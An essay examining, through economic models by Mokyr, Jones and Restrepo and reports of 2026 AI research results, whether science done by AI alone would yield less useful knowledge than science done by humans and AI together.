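# Would science without human researchers produce less useful knowledge than science done by humans and AI together?

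## What is being compared, and what counts as useful knowledge?

For most of the history of science, people have done research with the help of tools. Telescopes and microscopes extended the senses, and from the 1940s electronic computers did calculations that no person could finish by hand. AI systems now also do work that once seemed possible only for scientists, such as proposing a hypothesis, proving a theorem or choosing the next experiment. An early example was Adam, a laboratory robot that worked on yeast genetics in the 2000s. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts it as the first machine to discover something new through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. If this trend continues, a society could eventually leave all research to machines. Would it then produce less useful knowledge than a society that kept human scientists working with the same machines?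 The question is partly for economists and partly for philosophers of science, and much of the answer depends on how one sets up the comparison.

By December 2026 AI could do much of the research in mathematics, but how much it could do in other fields was less certain. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Mathematicians had tried for more than 150 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of the prime numbers. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. In September OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a fluid's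 motion can become infinitely violent in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents searched in parallel for some 88 hours, according to *AI科研成果井喷，人类科学家何为* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Banyuetan. The amount of human help such results need varies a lot. Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to press coverage cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Laboratory science looks harder for AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% on BioBasicsBench, a November test of reading real microscope images and instrument data, according to Banyuetan. King still thinks human scientists have a better feel for physical experiments and are better at picking out questions that are important rather than merely solvable.

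### Two societies

The comparison is between two societies with the same population, AI systems and research resources: laboratories, materials, money and compute (the computing capacity available to run AI systems, which is finite at any moment). In the AI-only society, AI systems do all the research. In the mixed society, human scientists also take part, although AI does most of the work and does it more cheaply than they do. The societies are otherwise the same, and in both, people take the medicines, rely on the forecasts and argue about budgets.

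The condition about equal resources matters because the comparison would favour the mixed society from the start if it had everything the AI-only society has plus its human scientists. Under equal resources, a robot can't use the bench where a human chemist works. The chemist also has a counterpart in the AI-only society who does some other job, and whose earnings may pay for more compute.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys described something close to the AI-only society in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He distinguished a "hybrid scenario", in which people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, from an "automated scenario", in which science is completely automated. In the hybrid scenario, whoever builds a model or simulation has to balance computational requirements against the needs of the people who will use it. In the automated scenario,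 one can ignore human mental abilities. Humphreys found the automated scenario more philosophically interesting, but set it aside because he expected the near future to be hybrid. *More-than-human science*, an essay in the magazine Aeon, revisits the automated scenario in light of generative AI. It imagines machines that pursue questions no human scientist has a motive to pursue, and that may arrive at knowledge beyond what human brains can grasp.

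The AI-only society mostly fits Humphreys's automated scenario. No humans do science there, so less of it has to be fitted to human minds. But people still depend on the results, so something has to put the findings into a form that a surgeon or a farmer can use.

### Useful knowledge

Useful knowledge is knowledge that lets people make, cure, predict or decide something better, or that leads to further knowledge that does. The second part of this definition includes work such as pure mathematics, which may go a very long time without an application.

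The term "useful knowledge" comes from economics, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has done the most to give it a structure. He wanted to explain why growth continued after the Industrial Revolution when earlier spurts had always died out. Mokyr (2002), in *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which describes natural phenomena and the relations between them, and prescriptive knowledge, which consists of instructions that someone can carry out, like recipes. For example, knowing that crops respond to fertiliser is propositional knowledge, while instructions on how much to spread and in which month are prescriptive. Mokyr restricts the term to knowledge of nature, which excludes subjects such as economics and law. The definition above is wider, because a better way to run a hospital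 or an auction also helps people to decide.

In Mokyr's account, every technique has an "epistemic base", meaning whatever a society knows about how and why the technique works. At its narrowest, the base is only the knowledge that the technique works. People can improve a technique, extend it or adapt it to new conditions only as far as the base allows, and inventions with a narrow base tend to stop developing soon after they appear. A narrow base can also delay a technique's adoption. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize committee's background paper, gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who realised that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but did not know why. Had he been able to show that handwashing kills dangerous bacteria, his idea might have taken hold sooner.

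Mokyr was writing about people, but his definition of a society's useful knowledge also covers knowledge held by machines. He includes everything the society's members know and everything in its storage devices. A cure that exists only on a server therefore counts as fully as one that every doctor knows by heart, and the AI-only society loses nothing merely because no human knows its science. "Density", his measure of how much of the total people share, would probably fall. Mokyr had no reason in 2002 to ask whether a human has to hold the epistemic base, the knowledge of why a technique works. An AI system with that knowledge can improve the technique, but his definitions leave open whether something useful is still missing when no person knows why it works.

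Which society produces more useful knowledge can also depend on whether we count new results, results that people apply, or results that people understand. Suppose both societies have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code. In the mixed society, a group of number theorists spends the next three years working out why the hypothesis is true, while the AI-only society spends the same money proving another theorem. If we count new results, the AI-only society is one theorem ahead, because the number theorists have added none. If we count applied results, the two societies may be level, because anyone can rely on a certified theorem without following the argument, and the extra theorem may have no application yet. If we count understood results, the mixed society is ahead by one major result.

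Mathematicians are already working on that gap. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) records that two days after the release he had a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright. On November 25 Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and again with Claude, posted a version of the code in about 76,000 lines. So AI does part of the distilling too. An AI-only society might well produce readable explanations, but it would lack people whose job is to read them.

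Scientists may want to understand things whether or not anyone benefits. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle-physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They grant that it would revolutionise science and technology, but say that as scientists they would still not be satisfied with it. This may be a good reason to keep human science going, but scientists' dissatisfaction would not reduce the enormous amount of useful knowledge the oracle supplied. The claim that human scientists add useful knowledge therefore needs a separate argument from the claim that human science is worth keeping for other reasons.

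### Why adding scientists might seem unable to hurt

The simplest case for the mixed society needs no view about what humans are good at. It goes like this:

1. Whatever the AI systems do in the AI-only society, the same systems could also do in the mixed society.
2. The human scientists produce some further ideas, data and results. Where these are good, the AI systems and the public make use of them.
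3. Where these are bad, everyone ignores them, and ignoring them costs nothing.
4. So the mixed society ends up with at least as much useful knowledge as the AI-only society.

Economists call the assumption in step 3 free disposal, meaning that one can discard what one does not want without using any resources to do so. Let K(A, H) be the useful knowledge a society gets from AI resources A and human scientists H. Free disposal then implies K(A, H) ≥ K(A, 0).

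The argument shows only that the mixed society would know at least as much as one with only AI researchers, not that it would know more. It would apply equally to a society that added astrologers, provided that ignoring them took no time or resources. Anyone who thinks the mixed society would know more would need to identify something human scientists contribute that the AI systems would not have produced with the same resources.

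The "at least" claim can also be wrong. Step 1 assumes that the AI systems have the same resources in both societies, but human scientists use some of those resources. If total resources are R and the scientists use c, the comparison is between K(R − c, H) for the mixed society and K(R, 0) for the AI-only one. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and AI turns each unit into one useful result. If the scientists use five units and produce three results, the mixed society gets 98 results and the AI-only society gets 100. If they produce six, the mixed society gets 101.

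The argument can also fail because humans can interfere with an AI system's work, and the system can seldom avoid this by ignoring them when they share a laboratory. It may have to explain its plan, wait for a signature or remove a mislabelled sample from its data. In some experiments, teams of humans and AI did worse than the AI alone. Humphreys's hybrid scenario involves a less obvious form of interference, since models built partly to suit human readers may not be the ones that work best for the machines.

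Human scientists might also delay the use of the AI's results without interfering with its work. A regulator could hold back a drug until human experts have reviewed the evidence. In the Nobel Prize paper's summary of Mokyr's history, many established groups resisted a new technology because they felt it threatened their privileges, and scientists whose careers are at stake could do the same. Such delays reduce the number of results that people apply, but not the number of new results. Human scientists could also speed up the use of what AI finds. Doctors in Semmelweis's day might have listened earlier to someone who could explain why he was right, and people might trust human experts more than machines.

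### Complements, substitutes and comparative advantage

Getting from "no less" to "more" requires the economic concepts of complements and substitutes. Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose AI designs ten times as many promising drugs as before, but only people can run the clinical trials. Each doctor who can run a trial then becomes more valuable. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other. If an AI system reads X-rays as well as a radiologist for less money, a hospital has less reason to hire another radiologist. These relations can change. If AI learned to run clinical trials, it would become a substitute for the doctors who run them.

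In everyday use, "complementary" has a looser meaning. King calls the abilities of AI systems complementary to those of human scientists, meaning that each side is better at different things. That may be a fair description of 2026, but a difference in strengths does not by itself show that more AI raises the value of a human scientist. The difference also lasts only until AI systems match human scientists at the things humans now do better.

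A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work by doing it than someone else would. This is why a person can be worth employing even if a machine is better at every part of the job. For example, an AI system might be able to check 100 proofs or classify 10 soil samples in an hour, while a soil scientist could check one proof or classify one sample. Each sample takes the AI system six minutes, in which it could have checked ten proofs. If the scientist classifies a sample, she frees the system to check those ten proofs, but if she checks a proof, she saves it only 36 seconds. They therefore produce more in total if she works on the samples.

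The example depends on compute being scarce. With unlimited compute, the six minutes she saves would be worth nothing, since another copy of the system could classify the sample at once. The example also depends on what her work costs. If an hour of the AI system costs ten dollars, the six minutes saved by her hour of classifying are worth one dollar, and a bench and reagents for that hour may well cost more.

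## How much do human researchers matter while AI can do only part of the work?

The soil scientist adds so little in that example because the AI system could classify the samples without her. If it couldn't, every project that needed a classified sample would have to wait for her, however many proofs the system checked in the meantime. In much of science in late 2026, AI still did only some steps of a project cheaply and well, and people did the rest. How much people matter in such projects depends on how the steps fit together.

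### Research as a set of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones answers this question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) with a model that treats research as a large number of tasks. Developing a cancer drug, for instance, requires identifying a mutation, working out the structure of the protein involved, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. (Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, but the example below has only AI.) A laboratory with a fixed budget assigns each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and then decides how much of each task to pay for.

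Three quantities determine how fast the research goes:

- The share of tasks that AI can do, γ (gamma). If γ is 0.9, AI can do nine tasks in ten and only people can do the tenth.
- AI's cost advantage at the tasks it does, C. If C is 100, a dollar spent on AI gets as much done as a hundred dollars spent on people. C is never below 1, because the laboratory would hand the work back to people if they were cheaper.
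- The strength of bottlenecks, θ (theta), which describes how far doing one task very well makes up for doing another badly. Jones takes it to be below zero. The further below zero it is, the more the weakest tasks hold back the whole.

One can think of θ as a choice of average. Setting θ = 1 gives the ordinary average, where a high number can make up for a low one, as a brilliant answer on an exam makes up for a blank. Setting θ = −1 gives the harmonic average, which stays close to the lowest numbers, much as a rocket without an engine doesn't fly, however good its other parts are. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) gave the example of a cancer project where researchers start with a productivity of 1 at every task and then become infinitely good at half of them. Their average productivity becomes infinite with the ordinary average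 but rises only to 2 with the harmonic average.

Let the speed-up be the progress that a fixed budget buys, divided by what the same budget would buy if people did everything. In Jones's model this is

speed-up = 1 / [γC^(−b) + (1 − γ)]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

With θ = −1, b is one half and the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / [γ/√C + (1 − γ)]².

Suppose a project has 100 equally important tasks and a budget of $100, and people charge $1 for a unit of work on any task. If people do everything, the laboratory buys one unit of each task, and we can call that rate of progress 1. Then AI learns to do 90 of the tasks for a cent per unit, so γ is 0.9 and C is 100. With θ = −1, the best plan is to spend on each task in proportion to the square root of its cost per unit, so an AI task gets a tenth as much money as a human one. Each of the ten human tasks gets $5.26, which buys 5.26 units of work,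 and each of the 90 AI tasks gets about 53 cents, which buys 52.6 units. The harmonic average of the units bought across all 100 tasks is 27.7, so research goes about 28 times as fast as when people did everything. The formula gives the same result, since 0.9/10 + 0.1 is 0.19 and 1/0.19² is 27.7.

The ten human tasks are a tenth of the total but now take $52.63 of the $100, because AI has become so cheap that even large amounts of its work cost little. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. When an input gets cheaper, its share of spending grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. In Jones's model the elasticity is 1/(1 − θ), which is one half here. Jones said in his talk that "Bottlenecks save labor", but they save only part of it. The laboratory buys about half as much human work as before, though it puts five times as much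 into each of the ten tasks that still need people.

Better AI can't raise the speed-up above 100. If AI's work were free, the laboratory would spend all its money on the ten human tasks and get ten units of each. The harmonic average of ten human tasks at 10 and ninety AI tasks at infinity is 100.

### Taking the humans away

In the AI-only society, nobody does those ten tasks. A harmonic average that includes a zero is zero, and so is the average for every θ at or below zero. Progress therefore stops, no matter how much the society spends on the other ninety tasks. The previous section's condition of equal resources doesn't change this, because the money the society saves on scientists can't get the ten tasks done.

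AI would more realistically do the last ten tasks badly or at great expense than be unable to do them at all, so a complete stop is too harsh a prediction. If AI costs four times as much as a person on those tasks, then by the same formula the AI-only society advances about 12 times as fast as all-human research, and the mixed society nearly 28 times as fast. If AI costs a hundred times as much, the AI-only society advances at only 0.84 times the all-human rate, even though its machines are a hundred times cheaper than people at nine tasks in ten.

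The size of AI's contribution is very sensitive to θ, which is hard to measure. If people still do a tenth of the tasks, AI can speed up research by a factor of at most 10 when only the worst task counts, 100 at θ = −1, and 1,000 at θ = −1/2. At θ = 0 there is no limit. But for any θ at or below zero, research still stops if an essential task goes undone.

The best direct estimate of θ comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who in 2019 analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found θ below zero in all of them and close to −1 in the median field. However, they based the estimate on differences between members of research teams, and people may not combine with AI the way they combine with each other. Jones also draws on history. He estimates that the amount of calculation a dollar buys rose by a factor of about 10¹⁷ in fifty years, while productivity in the whole economy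 roughly tripled. Statistical software runs in seconds a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't seem to be coming to understand the economy ten times faster than they used to. He admits that this is hard to measure. The history is also mostly about tools that became enormously better at a fixed set of tasks, which raises C, whereas AI systems keep taking on new tasks, which raises γ. In the model, raising γ matters much more.

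Jones starts from present-day laboratories, where about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, and assumes that machines already do half of all tasks. With θ = −1, making those machines infinitely good at what they already do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI does half of the machines' tasks, and telescopes, particle accelerators and buildings account for the rest, perfecting the AI alone would make progress only 1.44 times as fast. A superintelligence that also took over a quarter of the tasks people now do could make progress at most 4 times as fast, and one that took over 90% of them at most 225 times as fast. (The last figure is higher than the limit of 100 above because people would be left with a twentieth of all tasks rather than a tenth. That raises the limit to 400 times the all-human rate, which is 225 times the present rate because research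 with today's machines already runs at 1.78 times the all-human rate.) To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks people now do, however intelligent it is.

All of these are initial speed-ups. The evidence on economic growth and computer chips suggests that ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. If so, the later gains will be smaller.

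Jones expects the effect to vary a lot between fields. Superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but might speed it up only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit this expectation well.

A bottleneck is a reason to keep human scientists only if research needs people to get through it. Suppose a drug trial has to follow patients for five years to see who survives. The trial may well be the slowest step in the project, but it takes five years whether a person or an AI system runs it, so it delays research equally with or without human scientists. The same applies to time on a particle accelerator. Some of the strongest evidence that AI won't transform drug discovery quickly therefore doesn't support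 the claim that human scientists add useful knowledge.

### The tasks that are left for people

*Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, lists five roles that people still have and a condition under which each would end.

| Role | What people do | When the role ends |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Decide which questions are interesting and where the resources go | AI knows better than people which scientific questions people want answered |
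| Conceptual refinement | Turn a vague question into one that data can answer | AI surpasses people at this kind of reasoning |
| Experiments | Do the physical work, especially with live animals | Robots become better than people at physical experiments |
| Validation | Check that the statistics support the conclusion in words | Readers trust AI more than people to separate truth from hype |
| Filtration | Judge which results are good and important enough to read | Readers trust AI more than people to guide them |

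Conceptual refinement is perhaps the least familiar of these. A neuroscientist may want to know whether a group of brain cells "encodes" what an animal sees. But "encoding", "activity" and "correlation" each have several definitions, and the answer can depend on which ones she picks. Often she finds out what she meant to ask only after looking at the data. According to the article, current AI models can help with this but are not yet as good as people.

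Experiments and conceptual refinement fit Jones's model well, since an undone experiment or a muddled question can make a whole project fail. How long humans are needed for these two tasks depends on what AI can do. The human role in validation and filtration would end when readers change whom they trust, and trust need not follow ability. An AI reviewer has time to check the data and code behind every claim, which few human reviewers do, so it could become the more rigorous of the two well before doctors are willing to act on its conclusions. Until then, human reviewers would increase the number of results that people apply without increasing the number that are correct. Readers could also come to trust AI before it deserved it.

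Validation may not need many people. If thousands of AI agents search one open dataset, some will find a striking pattern by chance. The article proposes letting everyone explore a public dataset, then testing their findings on a second one kept private, as organisers of machine-learning competitions already do. An AI-only society could do the same.

Setting the direction of research is different again, because it depends on what people want. In a society where AI does all the research, patients, farmers and voters could still tell the AI systems which diseases to work on. Science may therefore need human wishes without needing human researchers, though this leaves open whether scientists are any better at choosing questions.

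### How much of research AI can do already

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its own research. In September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to deploy a system. In The Transmitter's terms, they had kept direction and filtration. OpenAI also cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

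*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's follow-up in November, gives estimated success rates for coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the type of task, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

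γ counts the tasks that a laboratory would do better to give to AI, so the 46% isn't an estimate of it. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if it is cheap and its failures are obvious, while one that fails one time in ten may not be if someone has to redo all its work to find the errors. AI's work can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

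An overall success rate can also hide the weaknesses that matter most. Suppose monitoring runs and writing serving code were the only two tasks, and equally important. The ordinary average of their success rates is 52%, but the harmonic average, which gives more weight to the lower rate, is 38%. In practice a laboratory would avoid the problem by having people write the serving code. This sort of reallocation makes the human share of the budget so large in Jones's example.

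Jones recommends estimating γ by splitting real research into small tasks and comparing AI with people on each one. His example is PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its creators divided the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and when Jones wrote in 2025, the best AI system could replicate 21% of the research. Any such estimate soon goes out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that it is becoming more difficult to tell how good they are.

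OpenAI's figures come from research done almost entirely on computers, but laboratory science also requires physical work. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports on a visit to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. One-armed robots there work on separate projects, and a track carries equipment from one robot to the next. The projects include microbes for better fertiliser and proteins that make snow or ice. Human scientists oversee the robots. Twenty years ago this kind of work took many hours of mixing and pipetting by hand, so automation has clearly moved many tasks from people to machines.

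But pipetting is easy to automate, because liquids and plates come in standard forms. The Transmitter reports that AI already runs experiments in a closed loop, choosing each one based on the results of the last, in chemistry with robots and in neuroscience with computer-designed images and sounds. Fully autonomous experiments on animal behaviour seem much further off, and the article says robots that are better than people at physical experiments are "many years away". GPT-6 Astra's mixed results with real microscope images also suggest that such robots are not close, although reading an image is probably easier for AI to learn than handling a mouse.

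So the value of γ in late 2026 depends on the field and the length of the task. In pure mathematics it may be close to 1, at least once somebody has stated the problem. In AI research it is perhaps around a half for tasks of a few hours, and lower for longer ones. It is probably lower still in fields that depend on live animals, patients or fieldwork, and the AI-only society would do very badly in those fields if it had to start today.

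### Will people keep some of the tasks?

Some economists expect people to keep doing part of the work for a good while. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing them. They think AI helps most where it has plenty of data to learn from and researchers must search a huge number of possible combinations, such as all the molecules that might bind to a protein, but they consider human judgment indispensable where data are sparse. They define judgment as the ability to tell what matters about a situation, practically and morally. It includes sensitivity to context, weighing conflicting goals, guessing at causes and seeing analogies.

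In their model, a society's new knowledge is its existing knowledge multiplied by the number of scientists and by their productivity, which is the product of their productivity at each of the four stages. Bottlenecks are weaker here than with Jones's harmonic average, because a tenfold improvement in designs speeds up everything tenfold, and there is no limit to this speedup. But research still stops if productivity at any stage is zero or if there are no scientists. The model assumes human scientists are necessary by multiplying by their number, so we can't use it to find out whether an AI-only society could produce new knowledge.

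The case for human judgment therefore rests on the economists' assumption that AI will find judgment hard for about ten years, though they don't rule out that it will eventually succeed. They wrote in March 2026, and the evidence since then is mixed. Alpöge's months of guiding Claude towards the Riemann hypothesis look very much like a scientist's judgment making a powerful tool useful, but OpenAI's single-prompt results don't. Mathematics may be a poor test, however, because a computer can check a proof, and a system that can check its own work can make up for weak judgment by trying many times. Judgment should matter more in deciding, say, whether an odd reading from a single patient deserves a trial.

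Agrawal and his colleagues also summarise a forecast of the whole economy's output by Christopher Tonetti and Chad Jones, a different economist from Benjamin Jones. The same logic applies there, because the tasks still done by slowly improving human labour are "weak links" that hold down total output. In Tonetti and Chad Jones's model, automation eventually makes growth accelerate, but output is only 4% higher after 20 years than it would have been at constant growth, and only 19% higher after 40. In related work, Chad Jones calculates that even infinite automation of all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by just 50%. We can learn little from these forecasts about how much AI will discover. An economy could have ten times as many new drug designs and grow hardly any faster, because people would still have to build the factories and look after the patients.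 Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because research is one bottleneck and putting its results to use is another.

Still, slow growth in output would keep people in research for decades only if automation within research were also slow, and forecasts of its speed differ greatly. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu left AI's effects on science out of his growth estimate because he thought large-scale advances of that sort were unlikely within ten years, but in mathematics they took about two years.

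### When AI takes over the last task

The main objection to the bottleneck argument is that human researchers remain important only until AI can do the last task. The table continues the worked example, with θ = −1 and AI costing a hundredth as much as people wherever it can do the work.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Speed-up in the mixed society | People's share of the budget | Speed-up in the AI-only society |
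|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 91% | 0 |
| 90% | 28 | 53% | 0 |
| 99% | 84 | 9% | 0 |
| 99.9% | 98 | 1% | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | 0% | 100 |

When 99.9% of research tasks are automated, all progress still depends on a few poorly funded human researchers, but at 100% the two societies are equal. The jump is sudden because AI is assumed to be unable to do the remaining tasks at all. If AI instead gets better at them gradually, the mixed society's lead shrinks gradually. With 90% of tasks automated, the AI-only society catches up as soon as AI can do the other 10% for the same price as people, even if it does them no better.

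Laboratories have a strong reason to automate the tasks that people still do if most of the budget goes to those tasks, so a high share of the budget doesn't show that people's position is safe. Biologists might enjoy a boom while AI produces more hypotheses than they can test, as hand-loom weavers did when spinning was mechanized but weaving was not. That boom would make better laboratory robots worth paying for.

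A possible reply is that the list of tasks changes. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, observes that computers vastly sped up key tasks in particle physics, yet people still perform a high share of the important ones. New tools can create new human tasks. For example, once a detector records more collisions than anyone can look at, somebody has to decide which ones to keep. If new tasks appear as fast as AI takes over old ones, γ may never reach 1.

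I think this reply is weaker for AI than for earlier machines.

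## Do human researchers add anything once AI can do every research task?

Earlier machines created new tasks that they couldn't learn, but an AI system that can learn any research task can also learn the new ones it creates. So suppose AI can do every part of research better than any human scientist.

In Jones's model, once AI can do every research task, science produces as much useful knowledge without human researchers as with them, because no laboratory would pay a scientist a dollar for work that AI does for a cent. But a scientist who did the same work for a cent would cost no more than the AI, and would free some compute for other work.

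### The case from comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith defends this argument for work in general. He says a human doctor should treat patients even when an AI would be five times better at it, if the same compute would produce more value in electrical engineering.

The same reasoning applies to research as long as compute is scarce. Human scientists should do whichever tasks save the most compute, and the AI can use the freed compute for research that would otherwise not happen. Unlike free disposal, this gives a reason to expect the mixed society to know more, though it doesn't show how much more. The soil scientist saved six minutes of an AI system's time by classifying for an hour, which matters a lot if the society has one such system and hardly at all if it has a billion.

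### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what happens as compute grows. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do any valuable work with a finite amount of compute. Replacing one unit of human work on a given task takes an amount of compute α, which may be enormous but is always finite. "Compute" here includes the energy for machines that computers control, so the definition covers physical work. Restrepo thinks that enough compute could also make up for a missing human touch, and he doubts that anyone would deny a sick child a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

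People and AI can both work on the same task, and their contributions add up:

work done on a task = human work + compute used / α.

If replacing an hour of human work takes 1,000 units of compute, then two human hours and 5,000 units of compute together do seven hours' worth of work.

Restrepo then sorts tasks by what happens to them as the economy grows. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task or the value of an extra unit of it does too. A task is supplementary if output can keep growing while both stay bounded. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Arts and crafts and hospitality may be supplementary, and he suggests the work of academic economists may be too.

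As compute grows, AI ends up doing some of every bottleneck task, even those where people have a comparative advantage. Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed*, the slides for his paper, uses the example of AI making all the bread and humans all the wine. With more compute, the supply of bread grows while the supply of wine stays the same. An extra bottle therefore becomes more valuable compared with an extra loaf, until it is worth moving some compute from bread to wine. This is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which allows a large country that trades with a small one to go on producing both goods.

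Suppose, using the soil scientist's numbers, that a project needs one classified sample, which takes an AI system six minutes, and one checked proof, which takes it 36 seconds. Ten scientists together can classify ten samples in an hour. If the society has only six minutes of AI time, full specialisation is best. The AI checks ten proofs, the scientists classify ten samples, and the society completes ten projects. If it has 11 hours of AI time, the AI would be idle for nearly all of it after checking ten proofs, so it classifies samples as well. The society then completes about 109 projects, with ten samples from the scientists and 99 from the AI.

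Without the scientists, the society would complete 100 projects in 11 hours of AI time. Together, the scientists save an hour of AI time, which is enough for nine more projects. With 22 hours of AI time, the society completes 200 projects without the scientists and 209 with them, so they still add nine. Before AI could classify samples, the society could not have completed any projects without them.

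Restrepo proves that this holds in general once AI does part of every bottleneck task:

1. If a person does one unit of a task, the society can move α units of compute from that task to others without doing any less of it.
2. Having the person's work is therefore the same as having α more units of compute.
3. People are most useful at whichever of their possible tasks has the highest α. Restrepo calls this α the compute-equivalent of their skill. For an hour of the soil scientist's work it is six minutes of AI time.
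4. The society's total resources are its compute plus everyone's work converted into compute.
5. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all resources doubles output. Output is therefore a constant, A, times the total:

output = A × (compute + human work in compute units).

Some supplementary tasks may stay entirely with people. People's work on them is still worth less than the compute needed to replace it, because otherwise AI would do those tasks too.

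### How much the scientists add to knowledge

Restrepo extends the model to science by assuming that the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the amount of research divided by knowledge to the power β. The exponent β is positive and measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 2, a society that knows twice as much needs four times as much research to keep knowledge growing at the same rate.

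He treats every research task as a bottleneck, so AI eventually does part of each one, and human research adds to AI research just as other work did above. If compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of knowledge also settles down to a steady rate. That can happen only if knowledge to the power β grows in step with research. In the long run, then,

knowledge is proportional to (AI research compute + human research work in compute units)^(1/β).

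The calculation for the AI-only society leaves out the human term. Restrepo gives no value for β, but if β = 2, the exponent means taking a square root. The table's last column shows how long the AI-only society would take to reach the mixed society's present level if compute tripled every year.

| Human research compared with AI research compute | Mixed society's knowledge compared with the AI-only society's | Time to catch up |
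|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 10 times as much | 4.2 years |
| Equal | 41% more | 7.6 months |
| 1% as much | 0.5% more | 3 days |

So the mixed society always leads, but its lead shrinks towards zero as compute grows. In the long run, knowledge grows at the same rate in both societies, because that rate depends only on β and the growth of compute.

The formula is less reliable in the early years, because knowledge depends on all research to date, not just this year's. With β = 2, the square of knowledge is a running total of past research. Suppose both societies start with the results of 50 years of human research, and scientists in the mixed society continue at the same pace. In both societies, AI does as much research as those scientists in the first year, and its research then triples every year. The formula gives the mixed society a lead of 41% in the first year, but the running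 total gives only 1%, because both societies inherited most of their knowledge. The lead peaks at 2.4% after three years and falls to 0.02% after ten.

How much human work is worth in compute is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could perform 10²¹. The second figure is already out of date. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a January estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI compute is equivalent to 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the total is about 3 × 10²². Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled during 2025.

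Restrepo also derives the share of compute that a society should devote to science. With β = 2, compute tripling every year and common assumptions about how people value the future, it is about a third. That share would have been 10²² operations a second in January 2026. If replacing a scientist takes as much compute as a brain, ten million scientists would then have been worth 10 to 1,000 times as much as the AI's research compute. With compute tripling every year, they would be worth only 1% as much as that compute after six to eleven years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the fall to 1% would take three to five years.

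But AI may need much less compute than a brain does. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, cites estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second for a language model like GPT-4 on reasoning tasks. GPT-4 couldn't do a scientist's job, but if a system that could needed as little compute, ten million scientists would already have been worth at most 1% of the AI's research compute. The most distant figure Restrepo mentions is 10⁵⁴ operations a second for the whole economy. Even at the highest estimate for a brain, ten billion people would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

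### What the scientists would earn

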